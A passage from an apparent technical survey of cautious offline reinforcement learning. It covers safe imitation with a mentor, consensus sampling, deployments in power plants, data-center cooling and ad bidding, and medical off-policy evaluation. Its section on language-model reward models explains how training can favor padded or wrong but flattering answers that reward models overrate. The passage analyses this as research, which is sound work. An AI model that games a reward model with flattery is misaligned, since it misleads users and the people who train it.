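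where $A$ is the number of actions, $w$ is the true model's starting weight, and $\alpha$ is a threshold that lets more models into the group as it shrinks. With three actions, a $w$ of 0.1 and an $\alpha$ of 0.001, the group always includes the truth with a probability of at least 99 percent. But the bound is about 760 billion, so it would allow the imitator to ask at every step for 760 billion steps.

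The imitator did much better in a small simulation. It learned to choose restaurant features for three clients of a travel agency, who would leave if the choices clearly stopped matching their tastes. It had about half a million models to consider. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help about 487 times per run, or for roughly 4 percent of the recommendations clients needed, and no client left.

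The simulation worked because the models were simple and included the true one. Nobody has found a practical way to approximate this imitator for a large language model. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues consider a group of separately trained models a possible step, but they hesitate to recommend it where a catastrophe is possible, because the group might leave out an important hypothesis. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar search for cautious but plausible hypotheses to guard against an agent's harmful actions, and also leaves its practical use as an open problem.

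*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a related method that is computable and needs only a few existing models. It draws an output from one of the models and tends to accept it only if enough of the others also assign it a high probability. Suppose there are three models and the user trusts that two are safe, without knowing which. The method accepts an output with a probability equal to the average of the two lowest probabilities the models assign it, divided by the average of all three, so it never accepts an output that only one model could produce. After a set number of failed attempts, it gives no answer.

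The risk of an unsafe output is at most the number of attempts allowed times the average risk of the two safest models. But two safe language models can assign very different probabilities to the same long text. Kalai and colleagues warn that the overlap between the models' probabilities may shrink exponentially with the length of the output, and the method would then almost never answer.

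## Observations from systems in use: industrial control, medicine and language-model training

Engineers have used policies trained offline with pessimistic methods to run data-center cooling, set advertising bids and advise power-plant operators. An operator, an older controller or fixed limits usually restrain these policies, much as the mentor restrains Cohen and Hutter's agent. In a 2026 survey that includes field deployments, Rawat found no confirmed production system that uses conservative Q-learning, implicit Q-learning or a method with a learned world model as an unconstrained controller. The results of these deployments therefore reflect the safeguards as well as the penalties for uncertainty.

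### Advice to power-plant operators

DeepThermal recommends settings for the valves, fans and burners of coal-fired generating units. Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2021) report its use at four plants in China in *DeepThermal*. They trained it on one to two years of operating records, or one to two million steps at intervals of 20 to 30 seconds. The reward weighted combustion efficiency at 0.8 and lower nitrogen oxide emissions at 0.2. A separate estimate tracked violations of limits on load, pressure and temperature.

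Like MOPO, the method trains a policy partly on steps from a learned simulator, but it checks each simulated step in two ways. It first adds small random changes to the simulator's input and discards the step if the prediction moves too much. It then estimates how common the state and settings are in the log. If this density $p$ is below a threshold $l$, the method shrinks the reward to

$$\frac{r}{1+\kappa\,(l-p)}.$$

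With $\kappa$ at 5, a step that falls 0.2 below the threshold keeps half its reward. Because the method divides the reward instead of subtracting from it, recording profit in cents instead of dollars would not weaken the penalty. But dividing a negative reward would make the unfamiliar step more attractive, for example by turning −1 into −0.5, so Zhan and colleagues define the reward to be positive.

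In the trials, operators adjusted the plants by hand to follow the recommendations. At the Nanning plant, combustion efficiency rose by at most 0.52, 0.31 and 0.48 percentage points at three loads, within about an hour. At the Langfang plant, the largest increases were 0.65, 0.56 and 0.51 points, in tests that lasted one to two hours. A lasting improvement of half a point would save a large unit more than 4,000 tons of coal a year.

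These tests reported the largest increase in efficiency over its starting value, which favors lucky readings. If efficiency varied randomly around a constant average with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, the highest of 60 independent readings would be about 0.46 points above that average. Readings taken a minute apart would be correlated, so the actual bias would be smaller. Other measurements also improved. In one test the exhaust gas cooled from 136.7 to 128.1 degrees, and in another the unburned carbon in the ash fell from 0.56 to 0.38 percent, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. But no similar unit ran under ordinary control at the same time, so the tests cannot separate the effect of the recommendations from changes in the coal or from operators paying closer attention. A two-hour test also could not reveal slow damage, such as corrosion.

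Zhan and colleagues do not report how far the recommended settings were from past ones. The control-room display marks settings that differ moderately or greatly from the recommendation, so the plants had the information to measure this.

### Two thousand hours of data-center cooling

Some of the same researchers later tested a controller that acted without an operator and ran for much longer. In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained policies for two server rooms in a commercial data center in China. Each room has 10 or 11 cooling units, and the policy sets each unit's fan speed and water valve every five minutes. The training data were about 320,000 steps, recorded over 20 months in one room and 15 in the other while conventional controllers adjusted each unit according to its own sensors.

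The method builds on TD3+BC, so it penalizes the squared distance between the policy's action and the recorded one. It also uses the principle that the basic laws of motion look the same when time runs backwards. The researchers train one model to predict how the room will change and another to predict the reverse change. The two predictions should cancel out, and the method penalizes actions for which they don't. This check gives the policy some guidance about settings that are missing from the log.

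The main measure is the energy the cooling units use as a percentage of the energy the servers use.

| | Existing controllers, May | Policy runs 4 units, May | Policy runs 6 units, September | Policy runs all units, October–November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room A | 4.32–4.42 | 3.62–3.68 | 3.63 | 3.40 |
| Room B | 6.03–6.04 | 5.16–5.19 | 5.06 | 4.85 |

The reductions range from 14 to 21 percent. These units use little energy compared with the servers, so the saving is about 1 percent of what the servers consume. The policy ran for more than 2,000 hours during 2024 and never broke the temperature limit.

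The researchers chose periods with similar server loads but did not assign them at random, and the largest reductions come from comparing autumn with May. Two further tests make a seasonal explanation less likely. In Room B, the policy ran four units for two weeks, the old controllers ran them for the next two, and the policy used less energy at every level of server load. When the policy took over all the units in each room, the percentage fell while the incoming water temperature and water pump speed stayed steady. This also suggests that the savings did not come from shifting work to the equipment that chills the water.

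The policy differed from the old controllers more in its actions than in the temperatures it produced. It generally ran the fans more slowly and opened the water valves slightly wider. Fan power rises with the cube of speed, so a 10 percent cut in speed reduces fan power by 27 percent. The old controllers had held several fans almost constant for long periods, while the policy adjusted them continually. In the two-week runs, the air behind the servers stayed close to 30 degrees under the policy, while under the old controllers it clustered around 29 and 31.5. The comparison of fan and valve settings covers only two days under each controller, so it shows the direction of these changes but not how often the policy chose settings that were not in the log.

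A simple filter also slowed changes in the controller's output. The units received the average of the policy's latest output and the four before it. If the policy's output went from a steady 60 percent fan speed to a steady 40, the fan would run at 56, 52, 48 and then 44 percent, and reach 40 after 20 minutes.

### Small changes to a bidding rule

Meta used conservative Q-learning to tune the rule that bids on behalf of its advertisers. Korenkevych, Cheng and colleagues describe the work in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Production Bidding Policies* (2023). They started from the rule already in use, which has a couple dozen parameters, used neural networks to find better values for them, and then discarded the networks. The new policy could therefore differ from the old one only in the values of those parameters.

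The old rule always made the same bid in the same situation, so its ordinary records could not show what other bids would have earned. For two weeks before the agent learned offline, the team added random variation to the bids on a small share of traffic, usually with a standard deviation of 5 percent. This lowered performance on that traffic by about 0.5 percent and produced records of 1.2 billion bidding decisions.

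The conservative penalty compared bids like those in the data with other bids up to 50 percent above or below the old rule's choice. Nearly all the recorded bids were within 15 percent of that choice, so about 70 percent of the range contained almost no data. The penalty therefore pulled the policy toward a narrow band around the old rule's choices.

Two tests, each a week long and covering about 50 billion ad impressions, compared the new rule with the old one. The new rule did better by 0.17 percent in the first and 0.16 percent in the second, and both 95 percent confidence intervals were above zero. The gains are small, but this is the best-controlled evidence among the industrial cases because each test ran the two rules side by side.

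The second test ran after launch, when the new rule was already standard. Its similar result suggests that the new rule's advantage did not depend on competing mainly against the old one. The test does not show how much the whole market gained, because advertisers bid against one another and some of a better rule's gains can come at the expense of other campaigns.

### Narrow controls and fallbacks

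Other recent systems also limit the learned policy to a small part of the decision. *Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Objective-Weight Adaptation in Three-Sided Marketplace Dispatch* describes a food-delivery platform whose existing optimizer assigns orders to couriers. The learned policy only picks a multiplier that sets how the optimizer weighs speed against combining orders in one trip. In live tests that alternated between the new policy and the old one, couriers combined more orders and spent less time per order, and service to customers did not get worse. The optimizer still enforced its usual constraints, so even a bad multiplier could not produce an assignment that violated them.

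A fallback controller serves a similar purpose to a penalty for uncertainty. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports energy savings of about 9 and 13 percent in live tests at two commercial sites. Rawat notes that the system returned control to the existing controller whenever it found no safe action.

*Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) describes a temperature controller for an industrial distillation column that engineers trained on historical data with Cal-QL. They then continued training it online, so it could move beyond its original records. The case for pessimism is weaker where mistakes do little harm. *Offline Reinforcement-Learning-Based Power Control for Application-Agnostic Energy Efficiency* (2026) describes an offline-trained agent that limits a processor's power while benchmark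 programs run, where a poor choice would mostly waste time or electricity. The agent greatly reduced energy use with a tolerable slowdown.

### Treatment policies judged on past records

Medicine is a standard motivation for offline learning, but Rawat finds no confirmed deployment in healthcare. Hospitals can't cheaply or safely experiment with live treatment decisions, often can't randomize them, and may wait a long time for results. Researchers must therefore judge a treatment policy mostly by *off-policy evaluation*, which estimates from past records how patients would have done under it.

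The most direct way to evaluate a new policy from patient records is to give more weight to patients whose recorded treatment matches what the policy would have chosen. Suppose there are 10,000 records, each with ten treatment decisions. If clinicians made the policy's choice 70 percent of the time at each decision, about 282 patients received exactly the treatment it recommends. At 40 percent, only about one patient did. A policy that stays close to clinicians' habits is much easier to evaluate, so a hospital that requires convincing evidence from its records will tend to reject policies that depart further from those habits, even if the training method allowed them.

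Other estimates use a learned value function and can also rank policies wrongly. Rawat shows this in a simulated pricing problem, where the true value of every policy is known. Never offering discounts was worth 3.95, and a policy trained with conservative Q-learning was worth 3.64. Using records from a single policy that chose discounts at random, the estimator valued the two policies at about 3.72 and 3.81 respectively, so it ranked the worse one higher. The records contained every discount but few of the market conditions that the best policy would produce. Using records from seven past policies, which covered those conditions, the estimator ranked the two correctly.

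Medical records can also omit the reasons for treatment, a problem that pessimism does not address. Suppose a drug lowers the death rate from 40 to 30 percent in severely ill patients and from 10 to 5 percent in mildly ill ones. Doctors give it to 90 of 100 severe patients and 10 of 100 mild ones, but the records omit how ill each patient looked. Among treated patients, 27.5 percent die, compared with 13 percent of untreated ones, so the drug appears to double the death rate although it helps both groups. With a million such records, an uncertainty penalty would be close to zero and the learner would confidently avoid the drug. Rawat notes that estimating a policy's effect from records requires assumptions about why people received their treatments, as well as enough data.

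Conservative methods should mostly recommend treatments that clinicians often use in similar cases, because they penalize rarely used ones. In an intensive care unit where nearly every patient receives a drug, they would usually recommend giving the drug rather than waiting. Whether this protects patients depends on how good past practice was. Conservative methods can also miss much of the possible improvement, as MOPO's cautious policy did in the simulated HIV task.

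### Cautious scores for language models

Companies train language models partly by having people compare answers, then training a *reward model* to predict which answers people will prefer. The language model then learns to produce answers with high scores. OpenAI trained InstructGPT this way in 2022, using tens of thousands of labeled prompts. Training for high scores favors answers that the reward model overrates, just as planning in a learned world model favors plans that the world model overrates.

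Training several reward models and combining their scores for each answer cautiously can reduce this problem. One method uses the lowest score, and another subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from the average. The table shows three possible answers to a question and uses a multiple of 1.

| Answer | Scores from three models | Average | Lowest | Average minus deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
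| Plain and correct | 6, 7, 6 | 6.3 | 6 | 5.9 |
| Long and padded | 9, 9, 3 | 7.0 | 3 | 4.2 |
| Wrong but flattering | 8, 8, 8 | 8.0 | 8 | 8.0 |

The padded answer has a higher average score than the plain one, but the plain one ranks higher on both cautious scores because the models score the padding differently. But all three models overrate the flattering answer by the same amount, so it ranks first under every method. Reward models trained on the same comparisons are likely to share such errors. If the people who made the comparisons tended to prefer flattery, each model can learn that preference.

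Adding models to an ensemble reduces only the errors that the models do not share. Suppose each model's errors have a standard deviation of 1, made up of a shared part with a standard deviation of 0.8 and an individual part with a standard deviation of 0.6. Among 1,000 equally good answers, the one that a single model rates highest will be overrated by about 3.2 on average. Averaging a very large number of models removes the individual part, but the top answer will still be overrated by about 2.6. Subtracting the standard deviation across models does not change which answer ranks highest, because the models disagree by about 0.6 on every answer and so every score falls by the same amount.

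A cautious score can still allow large changes in behavior, since it penalizes only answers on which the reward models disagree. It also applies only during training. The finished language model answers users without the reward models, so an unfamiliar conversation triggers no additional penalty.

### Whether caution limited the gain or the harm

The bidding study gives the clearest evidence on how much caution to use, because Korenkevych and colleagues varied the strength of the penalty in their simulator. With a penalty weight of 1, the policy barely changed and gained little. At 0.1, its performance stayed more than 0.5 percent above the old rule's after 400,000 training steps. With weaker penalties, its performance swung abruptly. They conclude that offline learning can reliably improve on the initial policy only while the new policy stays fairly close to it.

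In the data center, too, caution limited the gain, since weakening the pull toward recorded actions saved somewhat more energy. The effect of caution on harm was less consistent. The researchers compared several methods on a small test system with 22 servers and a stricter limit of 22 degrees for the cold air. Conservative Q-learning saved energy but let the air get too warm, while their own method stayed within the limit. A penalty on unfamiliar actions does not by itself prevent overheating, because familiar settings can also cause it when the servers are working hard. The researchers' reward also penalized high temperatures directly.

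Nobody varied the degree of caution in the power-plant trials, so they cannot show whether a less cautious policy would have burned coal more efficiently or caused an accident. In one Langfang test, the concentration of nitrogen oxides before treatment fell from about 128 to 119 milligrams per cubic meter. This drop probably came more from the weight on emissions in the reward than from caution, since caution keeps a policy near past operating settings, which had produced the higher level.
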